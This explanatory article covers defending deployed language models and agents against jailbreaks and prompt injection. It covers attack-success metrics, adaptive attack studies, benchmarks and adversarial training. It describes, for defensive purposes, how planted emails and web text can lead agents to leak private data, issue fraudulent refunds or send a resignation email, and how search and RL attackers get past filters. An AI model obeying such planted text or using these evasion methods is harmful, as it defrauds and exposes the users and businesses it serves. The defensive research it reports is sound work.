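# Defending deployed language models and AI agents against jailbreaks and prompt injection

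## What attackers try to make a deployed model do

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are attacks that use text to make a language model give an answer or take an action that the company running it meant to prevent. A language model takes in text and produces a continuation, and companies now use such models to answer customers, search documents, sort mail and write code. The attacker only has to write something the model will read, and needs no stolen password or bug in the software around the model.

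A deployed system usually involves a developer, which trains the model, and a deployer, which builds a product on it, such as a support assistant for a shop's website. One company can be both. OpenAI, for example, trains its models and also runs ChatGPT. Either party can add safeguards. Here the term means defences placed around the model, such as a filter that screens requests, and excludes the model's own training to refuse.

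### One sequence of tokens

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or short pieces of words. When a customer types a question to the shop's assistant, the question is only a small part of what the model receives. The system prompt comes first and contains the deployer's standing instructions, such as the shop's name, the tone to take and the subjects to avoid. The conversation so far follows. If the product looks things up, the software also adds what it has fetched, such as a product page or an email. The software joins all of this end to end, and the model predicts the next token from the whole.

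Special tokens label each part of a model's input as the system prompt, the user's words or the output of a tool, which is a function the model can call, for example to search, send email or run code. Developers train their models to give the system prompt priority over the user, and to treat tool output as information, not instructions. But this ranking is a learned tendency, and nothing in the architecture stops a model from following an instruction in the wrong part of the input. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking more by how a passage sounds than by its label. The paper also cites earlier work in which adaptive attacks, those designed against the particular defence in place, succeeded nearly every time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

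Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which someone types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to a similar flaw, which is that data and instructions do not reach the model through separate channels. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, accepts the comparison but warns against relying on it. A program can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because everything in the prompt feeds the same prediction.

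He prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", security jargon for a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is confusable by nature, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) describes this as the prevailing view among security researchers. The argument is based on how present models work and does not prove that all future models will be confusable. It also applies only to the model itself. A system that contains a confusable model can still do little damage if the software around the model limits what it can do when confused.

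### Who attacks and who is harmed

A jailbreak is input with which a user gets a model to do something its developer or deployer has forbidden. The user might want working phishing code, someone's personal details or instructions for a crime. MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, notes that single-message jailbreaks require only the public prompt interface, not access to the model's internals. A universal jailbreak is a method that works on most or all forbidden requests in a domain. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks than about a prompt that happens to work on one request, because an attacker has to find the method only once and can then use it for many questions.

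The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022, after SQL injection. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* records his distinction between prompt injection, which attacks an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt, and jailbreaking, which attacks the safety filters of the model itself. In direct prompt injection, the untrusted text comes from the user, who tries to override the deployer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that the model will read, such as a web page, email or file. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who never touches the recruiter's system has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve them.

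People use the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, while Willison (2024) complained that people kept using one term to mean the other. Direct injection does overlap with jailbreaking, and the two are nearly the same if jailbreaking includes getting around the deployer's rules as well as the developer's. Indirect injection is different because the attacker is not in the chat window, which is where anyone who thinks of it as a kind of jailbreak will look.

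Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections are easier to tell apart by who attacks and who is harmed than by the terms themselves. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets what they asked for, while the harm falls on others, such as the person who receives a phishing email or the company whose name is on the product. In an indirect injection, the user is usually a victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes the attacker as a third party and gives the example of someone who asks an agent to deal with the night's emails and ends up sharing bank statements with the sender of one of them. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) also places the harm on ordinary users of an application, and judges that it could be much greater than the harm from direct injection.

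NIST's taxonomy makes a related distinction based on what the attacker controls. A jailbreak requires query access, the ability to send the model messages, while an indirect injection requires control of a resource that the model will read. The attackers' aims also tend to differ. Jailbreakers mostly want misuse, an output that the owner's restrictions would have blocked. Someone who plants instructions may want to manipulate the system's results for their own purposes, extract private data, or make the service unusable for others.

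Who wrote a piece of text matters more than the route it takes to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes a web page that secretly adds an instruction to text a visitor copies. When the visitor pastes that text into a chatbot, the instruction arrives labelled as the user's own. This belongs with indirect injection because the user typed nothing hostile and is the one at risk, but a defence that trusts everything in the user's message would let it through.

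Jailbreaks and prompt injection both took their present shape in 2023. Until then, as Greshake and colleagues observed, researchers had assumed that the person typing was the attacker. In February that team showed that planted text could steer real products, including Bing's chat service and code-completion tools, and described possible consequences such as theft through email assistants and injected messages that spread themselves between mailboxes. In July Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, replaced the hand-made jailbreak with an automatic search. Optimising against small open models, they found strings of characters that made models comply with many different forbidden requests and also worked on commercial models to which they had no inside access. The attacks succeeded on up to 84% of forbidden test requests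 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. Those models are long out of date, but the finding that a machine could produce a universal jailbreak on one model and carry it to another has lasted. Criminal use of injection came more slowly. In November 2025 OpenAI had not yet seen attackers adopt it widely, though Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google's scans of public web pages found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than three months before.

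### A support bot in three versions

Suppose a shop runs a support bot on its website, and the first version only answers customers. The model reads the shop's system prompt and whatever the customer types, and its output goes only to that customer's screen. Only the customer can attack, and the worst outcome is a piece of text. It might be instructions for something dangerous, which the customer can then use against other people. How dangerous those instructions can get depends on what the model knows, which the shop didn't determine. The text might also be an abusive or false statement that the customer can share with the shop's name on it. The customer may also coax the bot into revealing its system prompt, which NIST calls prompt extraction, but this does real damage only if the shop has put a secret there.

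In the second version, the bot also reads the shop's support inbox so that it can answer questions from earlier correspondence. Anyone who can email the shop can now get text to the model without having an account or opening the chat. An outsider might send an email with an instruction about where customers should go to arrange a return. When a customer asks about returns and the software fetches that email, the bot may direct her to a page that collects card details, and she cannot see the email that caused the answer. Inbox access also makes an ordinary jailbreak more harmful, because a hostile customer may now get the bot to reveal other people's names, addresses and complaints. The worst outcome is therefore a leak of private correspondence or fraud against a customer.

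Researchers at the security firm Forcepoint consider a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarise, according to Help Net Security. That seems right for a bot that summarises public pages, but less so for the inbox bot, which reads private material and tells customers things they act on.

The third version can issue refunds. The model reads a complaint, looks up the order, calls the refund function, reads the result and writes to the customer. This makes it an agent, a language model that carries out a task in several steps using tools. The possible attackers are still the customer and anyone with the shop's email address, but they can now profit without a person believing a false answer. David C's rule for the worst case is to imagine that the attacker has direct access to the tools. If the refund function accepts any amount and any bank account, a stranger's email could drain the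 account that refunds come from. If it pays only to the card used for the order, and never more than the price, the loss is limited to undeserved refunds, even if the model is just as easy to fool.

In this last version, jailbreaks and prompt injection harm the same victim. A customer who talks the bot into an undeserved refund has jailbroken it, and a stranger who gets one by email has injected it, but the shop loses money in both cases. The attacks still differ in who carries them out, which affects how the shop can respond. The customer has an account and an order number, and the shop can close the account, while the sender of the email may be untraceable and can write again.

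### What the developer can change and what the deployer can

The developer controls the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. It can train the model further to refuse more reliably or to prioritize some instructions over others more consistently. If the developer also hosts the model, it can run its own safeguards on the traffic. OpenAI, for instance, combines training with automated monitors, which it can update faster than the model when a new attack appears.

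A deployer that rents access to a model never holds its weights. Some developers let customers fine-tune a rented model, or train it further on their own examples, but only through the developer's service and on the developer's terms. Most of what the deployer controls is outside the model. It writes the system prompt, chooses what the model reads, adds filters, and decides which tools the model may call and with what permissions. It can also keep logs. David C recommends recording tool calls in particular, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed calls may reveal them early.

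OWASP says that safeguards in the system prompt and in input handling help against jailbreaks, but that effective prevention requires continuing updates to the model's training, which leaves most of the work to the model's developer. For injection into a system with tools, David C recommends focusing on design, above all on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. He adds that if a business cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model at all. The shop's first bot therefore depends mainly on the developer's work, and its third depends mainly on the shop's own. Neither kind of work can replace the other because, as NIST points out, a weakness in one widely used model can reach every application built on it, and each application can add exposures of its own.

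All this assumes that the developer keeps the model's weights private. If it publishes them, anyone can download and run the model without the safeguards on the developer's servers. A deployer who wants a classifier or a monitor has to install one. Attackers can also train their own copy until it stops refusing, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention. No deployer can prevent this, and anyone who has such a copy doesn't need a jailbreak.

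However, retraining a model at home doesn't change the copy that answers the shop's customers. Having the weights still helps an attacker prepare for an attack on the shop, because they can inspect the whole model and test as many attacks as they can afford to run, without anyone logging the attempts. Keeping the weights closed prevents this only partly, since the strings that Zou and colleagues found on open models also worked against closed ones. NIST counts both open weights and public fine-tuning services as ways for an attacker to gain control of a model.

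## How robustness is measured

Researchers usually measure resistance to attack by the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attacker gets the intended result. A rate of 5% can mean very different levels of risk depending on whether a case is a single attempt or a whole test scenario.

### Attempts and scenarios

In a test of the shop's refund bot, a scenario would pair an ordinary task with an attacker's goal. For example, a customer asks about a late parcel while an attacker plants an email meant to trigger a refund to a stranger. Testers can attack each scenario many times. The success rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed. The success rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The rate per scenario can only rise with more attempts, so testers need to state how many they allowed for each scenario. The success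 rate within k attempts is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the first k attempts succeeds.

Suppose the shop attacks ten scenarios ten times each, and ten of the hundred attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 10%. If all ten successes came in one scenario, the rate per scenario is also 10%, and the shop has one vulnerability to fix. If one attempt succeeded in each scenario, the rate per scenario is 100%.

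The success rate a deployer needs to know depends on the attacker it expects. Someone who plants an instruction on a public page may get only one attempt at each agent that reads it, so the expected number of victims is the success rate per attempt multiplied by the number of agents. At a rate of 0.5%, a thousand agents would yield five expected victims. A thief who wants a particular shop's money can try repeatedly, so the shop needs to know how likely it is that at least one attack succeeds in the number of attempts he could make before anyone noticed.

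### From one attempt to a hundred

If k attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025 since replaced by newer ones, show how well this formula works in practice. The security firm Gray Swan attacked the model with its Agent Red Teaming benchmark. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the attacks came from a competition in which thousands of experts tried to break leading models, and Gray Swan kept those that worked on several of them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred. Some rivals, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, had rates as high as 92%.

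| Attempts | Measured | Formula, all scenarios equal | Formula, 37% of scenarios never fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The formula is close at ten attempts and badly wrong at a hundred, most likely because scenarios differ in difficulty. The first few attempts break the easy ones, and further attempts on those add nothing, while attempts on the hard ones keep failing. The last column shows a deliberately crude version of this idea, which assumes that 37% of scenarios can't be broken and that each attempt on the rest has about a 7.5% chance of success. Those two numbers come from the measured rates at one and a hundred attempts, so only the middle row tests the idea, and it fits well. That doesn't prove that 37% of the scenarios were unbreakable, because a scenario that breaks once in ten thousand attempts would look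 the same in this test.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that success on each individual jailbreak prompt rose with repeated attempts as it would if the attempts were independent, while the average over prompts usually rose far more slowly. Researchers disagree about the shape of that average curve. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that success chances across prompts follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, the share of prompts still unbroken after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, where a small α means that many prompts are very hard to break. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) accepts that differences between prompts slow the average's rise but disputes that it follows a clean power law. Until this is settled, a projection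 from ten attempts is not a reliable guide to the success rate after a thousand.

Attempts that resemble one another also flatten the curve. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test in which a hundred attempts were nearly identical because the prompt never changed and the model ran with randomness turned off. It recommends reporting how many distinct responses the attempts produced.

Anthropic also tested Opus 4.5 with an automated attacker that refines its attacks after each attempt. In coding tasks, with the model's extended reasoning off and no added safeguards, the attacker succeeded 0.7% of the time with one attempt and 17.5% of the time within 200 attempts. The formula predicts about 75% for 200 attempts. An attacker that learns from failure should succeed more often than the formula predicts, so these scenarios probably varied in difficulty even more than Gray Swan's.

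The same attacker's results on computer-use tasks show how a per-attempt success rate can mislead. Safeguards cut its success rate against the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, also without extended reasoning, from 28.4% to 18.9% at one attempt. Within 200 attempts, it succeeded in 85.7% of scenarios without the safeguards and 92.9% with them. All the 200-attempt figures in this test are multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests about 14 scenarios, so the apparent rise is probably due to a single scenario. Even so, the safeguards gave no visible protection against a persistent attacker. With extended reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in this test, but if there were only 14 scenarios, that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true attack success rate of nearly 20%.

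### Static and adaptive tests

A static test replays a fixed list of known attacks. It needs few resources, is repeatable, and lets researchers compare models on equal terms. In an adaptive test, the attacker keeps revising the attack until it gets past the defence or the budget runs out.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero when first published, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

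The team used four kinds of attacker. Each one repeatedly proposes attacks, scores the results and revises the best candidates.

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internals to calculate which changes to the text bring the forbidden output closer.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for getting nearer to success.
- Search has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, here for up to 800 queries per scenario.
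- Human attackers competed online for $20,000 in prizes, with over 500 people taking part.

The team ran only those of the four methods most likely to work against each defence. It also followed each defence's original test where it could, so the rates below can't be used to rank the defences.

Prompting defences add words to the model's input. Spotlighting marks parts of the input with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. In tests of both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated office and travel tasks while reading planted instructions, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and search attacks more than 95% of the time. The low rate for static attacks depended a good deal on the underlying model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack worked in 28% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 30% with no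 defence. RPO, a prompt optimised to block jailbreaks, failed against 98% of reinforcement-learning attacks and 96% of gradient attacks on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

The next three defences train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, failed against every reinforcement-learning attack on HarmBench. StruQ, which targets injection, failed in every case Nasr and colleagues tried. AgentDojo's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, but attacks found by search succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed to protect against new ones. Generating new attacks during training helped there, but only against the types of attack used.

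Filters are separate models that screen text for attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, search-based attacks got past Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor in at least 90% of scenarios, and past PIGuard in 71%. Many of the successful injections resembled routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many real notes.

The last two defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the suspect text. If the detector fails to repeat the key, Data Sentinel treats this as a sign that the text has taken control. The reinforcement-learning attacker got past this check every time, and the main model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the agent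 makes the same tool call again, MELON attributes the call to planted text. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

Human attackers did better still. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, while search succeeded in 69% of them. Yet most individual human submissions failed. In one MELON scenario on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, 0.4% of submissions worked, compared with 11.1% without the defence. MELON could therefore be accurately described as a large improvement based on the rate per submission, or as broken based on the rate per scenario. However, the contest paid people to shorten prompts that already worked, which makes its rates per submission hard to interpret.

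### Is the strongest attacker the right one to test against?

The case for adaptive testing has four premises:

1. A defence is only as good as its result against the strongest attacker it will face, because an attacker needs only one method that works.
2. Attackers can learn how a defence works, or guess from its responses, and change their method.
3. A static test contains only attacks that already exist, and their writers usually did not have this defence in mind.
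4. When researchers tuned known attack methods to defences with near-zero static rates, most of those defences failed.

A low success rate for static attacks is therefore poor evidence that a defence is robust. This does not mean that the next defence will fail too, and Nasr and colleagues do not claim that it will. They hold that testing can never prove a defence robust, and that the best possible result is that a serious attempt to break it fails.

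One objection is that the team gave its attackers a lot of computing power and tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. The team replies that a defence is not secure in any strong sense if it can be broken with a day's work on rented hardware. Where search succeeded on AgentDojo, the median number of queries to the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence, which also weakens the objection. But cost still matters to a deployer, since most attackers have a budget. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the price of breaking a model at $58 to more than $14,000.

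The attackers also had unusually good information. The search program had access to each filter's confidence score, which would normally be hidden in a real deployment. The human competitors didn't know which defences they faced, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. A stranger who emails the shop would have none of this information. The result of attacking MELON without inside knowledge suggests that secrecy helps somewhat but that a deployer shouldn't depend on it.

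I think the strongest objection to the study by Nasr and colleagues is that it mostly tested defences one at a time, while companies combine them. The team writes that its attacks also got past combined filters, but gives no separate success rates for those combinations. Its AgentDojo tests did include adding a filter to models that already resisted injection fairly well. Adding PIGuard reduced the search attack's success rate from 75% to 49% of scenarios against GPT-5 Mini, and from 96% to 64% against MetaSecAlign. Layers therefore helped, but not enough to protect anything valuable. The team also left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading untrusted text, because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The study's conclusion therefore covers defences that rely on the model or a filter to recognise an attack.

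Real attackers also risk detection, which nobody in the study did. This difference matters a lot for jailbreaks of a service that can close the attacker's account. It matters less for indirect injection, because an attacker can often practise on their own copy of a widely sold assistant and then send the victim a single polished email. The strongest-attacker test is right for deciding whether a safeguard can be trusted on its own, but too pessimistic for estimating how often the shop will lose money.

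### Ordinary and attacked performance

Some models give unsafe answers even when nobody attacks them, so an attack success rate alone does not show how much the attack contributed. MLCommons' AILuminate jailbreak benchmark therefore tests each model both with ordinary prompts and under attack. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) defines the "Resilience Gap" as the share of safe responses to ordinary prompts minus the share under attack. A model that drops from 80% safe responses to 60% under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points.

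For version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, released in October 2025, MLCommons tested 39 text models on 1,200 hazardous requests in 12 categories, both with and without disguising the requests using known jailbreak techniques. The same automated judge scored both sets of answers. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that the average safety score fell by 19.81 points under attack. In the results, published as *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 29 models dropped one grade under attack, six dropped two, and four kept their grade. None scored above "Good" under attack. All the models were open-weight, and MLCommons withheld their names, so the results show a general weakness but can't help a deployer choose between products.

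*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026), the successor to version 0.5, tested eight named open-weight models and found that unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The gap was larger in version 0.5, but the two versions used different models, prompts, attacks and judges, and Maple and colleagues warn against comparing them. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the version 0.5 figure. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or given answers that the judge misread.

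The judge makes mistakes. When Maple and colleagues checked it against human labels, it passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. The second rate can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the measured unsafe rates would then never be as low as 11% or 19%. The labelled sample must have been harder to judge than the benchmark's usual answers, and the judge's error rate on the usual answers is unknown.

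Researchers also disagree on what counts as a successful attack, so the same transcript can be a success by one study's definition and a failure by another's. One study counts any answer that isn't a refusal, another requires a real attempt to help, and a third requires an answer that achieves the harmful aim. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates, partly because of these differences.

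Both versions are also static and limited to one message per conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single-message attacks with longer conversations across 15 models. The attack success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% to 24.68% in the longer conversations, but the rate fell for some other models. AILuminate is therefore useful for showing that ordinary safety scores overstate safety under attack, but much less useful for predicting what a determined attacker would achieve.

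### Why false refusals belong beside attack success

A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Maple and colleagues call such a system "vacuously safe" and advise reading safety scores alongside measures of what the system can do. A model can also improve its score by learning to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the underlying request is harmless.

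Nasr and colleagues measured utility, the share of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks that the agent completed, alongside attack success. Utility is a broader measure than false refusals because agents also fail for other reasons, but comparing it with and without a defence shows what the defence costs. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | Legitimate tasks completed | Static attack success, per scenario | Search attack success, per scenario |
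|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate of these defences, but it also stopped the agent from completing nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The prompting defences barely reduced task completion, but they blocked almost no attacks.

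A model can become more secure without becoming less useful to legitimate users. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on malicious coding requests and on legitimate but sometimes sensitive ones. A fuller system prompt and a reminder to check files for malicious content raised its refusal rate on the malicious requests from 77.8% to 97.35%, and its success rate on the legitimate ones from 93.07% to 96.52%. The refusal rate alone would not have shown whether the model had simply become more likely to refuse any request.

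Even a low false refusal rate matters because most users are honest. If the shop's bot serves 10,000 customers a day and ten of them are attackers, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of honest requests turns away about a hundred honest customers to stop at most ten attackers. That may be worthwhile for refunds, where the shop can pass blocked cases to staff, but it would make no sense for questions about opening hours.

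### What a deployer's own test should record

Published attack success rates describe other systems, so the shop has to test its own. It should first record the exact configuration: the model and its version, the system prompt, the tools and their permissions, and which safeguards were on. It should also record settings that look minor, because they can change the results. Cisco found that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut attack success in longer conversations by almost 45 percentage points.

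For each scenario, the shop should write down who the attacker is, what text they control and what would count as success. "The bot issued a refund to a card that did not pay for the order" is a better criterion than "the bot behaved unsafely", because staff can check it in the payment log without needing a model to judge it. When a model has to judge the answers, a person should check a sample of its verdicts and record how often it counted a failed attack as a success and how often it missed a successful one.

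The shop should log every attempt separately, including failures, with its text, the response, any tool calls and the time. Goel and colleagues recommend a similar log for auditors, with hashes (digital fingerprints that reveal later changes). The shop can calculate any of the success rates from this log. If s of the M attempts on a scenario succeeded, the chance that a random k of them includes at least one success is 1 − C(M − s, k)/C(M, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two successes in 50 attempts, a random ten of them would include a success 36% of the time. The shop can average this figure over its scenarios. The calculation assumes that the order of attempts doesn't matter. If an attacker learns from earlier attempts, the shop should instead record how many attempts came before the first success.

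The record should also state whether the attacks were static or adaptive, what the attackers knew about the defences, how long they had and when they gave up. "No successful attack" is a much weaker result if the attackers spent an afternoon trying a public list of jailbreaks than if they had read the system prompt and worked for two weeks.

Finally, the shop should run real customer requests through the same configuration and count how many the bot wrongly refuses or fails to complete. These should include awkward ones, such as an angry complaint or a genuine email that contains instructions. The shop needs to repeat both halves of the test whenever the model, prompt or tools change, and a rented model may change without the shop doing anything.

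## Training a model to refuse and to rank its instructions

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, to resist attacks like those it was trained on, and to rank its instructions by who gave them. Because training changes the model's weights, every product built on the model benefits, including those whose deployers add no safeguards. But training only makes the right response more likely, and attackers look for inputs where it is still unlikely.

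### Refusing harmful requests

To teach refusal, a developer collects harmful requests and requests that only sound harmful, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. The developer then decides how the model should respond to each. Sometimes the right response is to help with only part of a request, such as by explaining how a refund scam works without writing the scammer's email. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses, a grader scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

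A model trained this way may learn what forbidden requests usually look like but not why they are forbidden, in which case a disguised request can get through. Training the model to reason over a written policy is meant to reduce this problem. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. The developer shows the model a policy along with a request, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before it answers. A second model grades the answers against the policy. The developer then trains the model on the good examples with the policy left out of the prompt, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy itself. The reasoning makes each answer slower and more expensive, and an attacker can still lie about the facts the policy applies to.

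The policy can also stay in the system prompt. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI with GPT-5-Mini and a copy they had trained further to rank its instructions. On difficult conversations modelled on real use, the retrained copy gave unsafe answers 0.7% of the time with a safety policy in its system prompt, compared with 6.6% for the original model. It was also safer than the original when both had the same policy. A written policy therefore helps more if the model has learned to put it above what the user says.

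### The adversarial training loop

Adversarial training uses attacks as training material. The developer repeats four steps:

1. Generate attacks that succeed against the current model.
2. Write or generate the right response to each one.
3. Update the model to make those responses more likely.
4. Search for new attacks against the updated model.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 2.5. In the tests, a user's conversation contains private data, such as a passport number, and the user asks for a summary of an email or calendar event that an attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the model calls a function that sends the data to the attacker. The attacker knows neither the data nor the conversation, so the planted text has to work in many conversations.

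The team searched for such texts in three ways. In the Actor-Critic method, one model writes injections and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that the target will make the harmful call. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that raise this probability. Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP, uses only the target's output and keeps the versions that bring the target closest to making the harmful call. In every setting, at least one method succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.0 in more than 70% of test conversations, and a highly successful text cost less than $10 to find.

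For training, the team had a model rewrite successful attacks into many thousands of variants. To get the right responses, the team added a warning not to reveal private data after the untrusted text and ran the attacked conversations again. It kept the responses in which the attack failed, and a classifier removed any that still tried to follow the planted instructions. The team fine-tuned the model on these responses and also used reinforcement learning. The training data included the email function but not the calendar function, so that the calendar tests would show whether the training carried over to a new tool.

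The table gives the share of test conversations in which the best text from each method succeeded, with no safeguards around the model:

| Tool | Search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, used in training | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, used in training | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, used in training | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, not used in training | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
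| Calendar, not used in training | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, not used in training | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%. Shi and colleagues call this a reduction of about 47%, but it is a drop of 47 percentage points, or 53% in relative terms. The training almost eliminated attacks made of random tokens, even on the new tool, but barely affected TAP there. This worst result came from one of the more realistic attacks, since TAP needs the least access to the model.

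A static test alone would have made the training look much more effective. When the team replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attacks succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The comparison between the models is also imperfect, because Gemini 2.5 was new and more capable as well as adversarially trained. The team suspects that its greater capability made it easier to attack in natural language, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow planted ones better. If so, the table understates the effect of the training.

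OpenAI uses a similar loop for the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to find injections. Before committing to an injection, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the draft several times. It has an advantage over outside attackers because they don't see the agent's full reasoning.

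In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI reports that other attacks led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that some used strategies its human testers hadn't found. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the discovered attacks, released it to all Atlas users, and used records of the successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards. The post is evidence that the attacker finds serious flaws, but it gives no success rates from before or after the update, so it doesn't establish that the retrained agent resists new attacks.

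### Ranking the sources of instructions

The instruction hierarchy sets whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's current version has four ranks: system, developer, user and tool. OpenAI reserves the system message for itself, and "developer" means whoever builds the application, so the shop's system prompt ranks second. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's first version, in 2024, had three ranks and used language models as judges.

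Guo and colleagues define the rule formally. Let B be the set of responses still allowed, initially every possible response, and let C be the set that satisfies the next instruction in order of priority. If B and C overlap, their overlap becomes the new B. Otherwise, B stays the same and the model ignores the instruction. Suppose the shop's system prompt limits refunds to £50, and a customer writes, "Refund me £80, and answer in French." No response can satisfy both the limit and the demand for £80, so the bot ignores that demand. It still answers in French, because that request conflicts with no higher-ranked instruction.

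Each training task in *IH-Challenge* has a high-ranking instruction, such as "Output must be valid JSON", an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that checks the response. A second model with no safety training fills the slot. It writes a message meant to make the model being trained break that instruction, tests it, and revises it until it reaches a limit on tries. The model being trained then gives several responses to the final message, and reinforcement learning rewards those that pass the check. The tasks are deliberately easy, so that failures come from prioritizing the wrong instruction and not from a lack of ability. Because a program does the grading, the model also can't earn a reward by fooling a judge.

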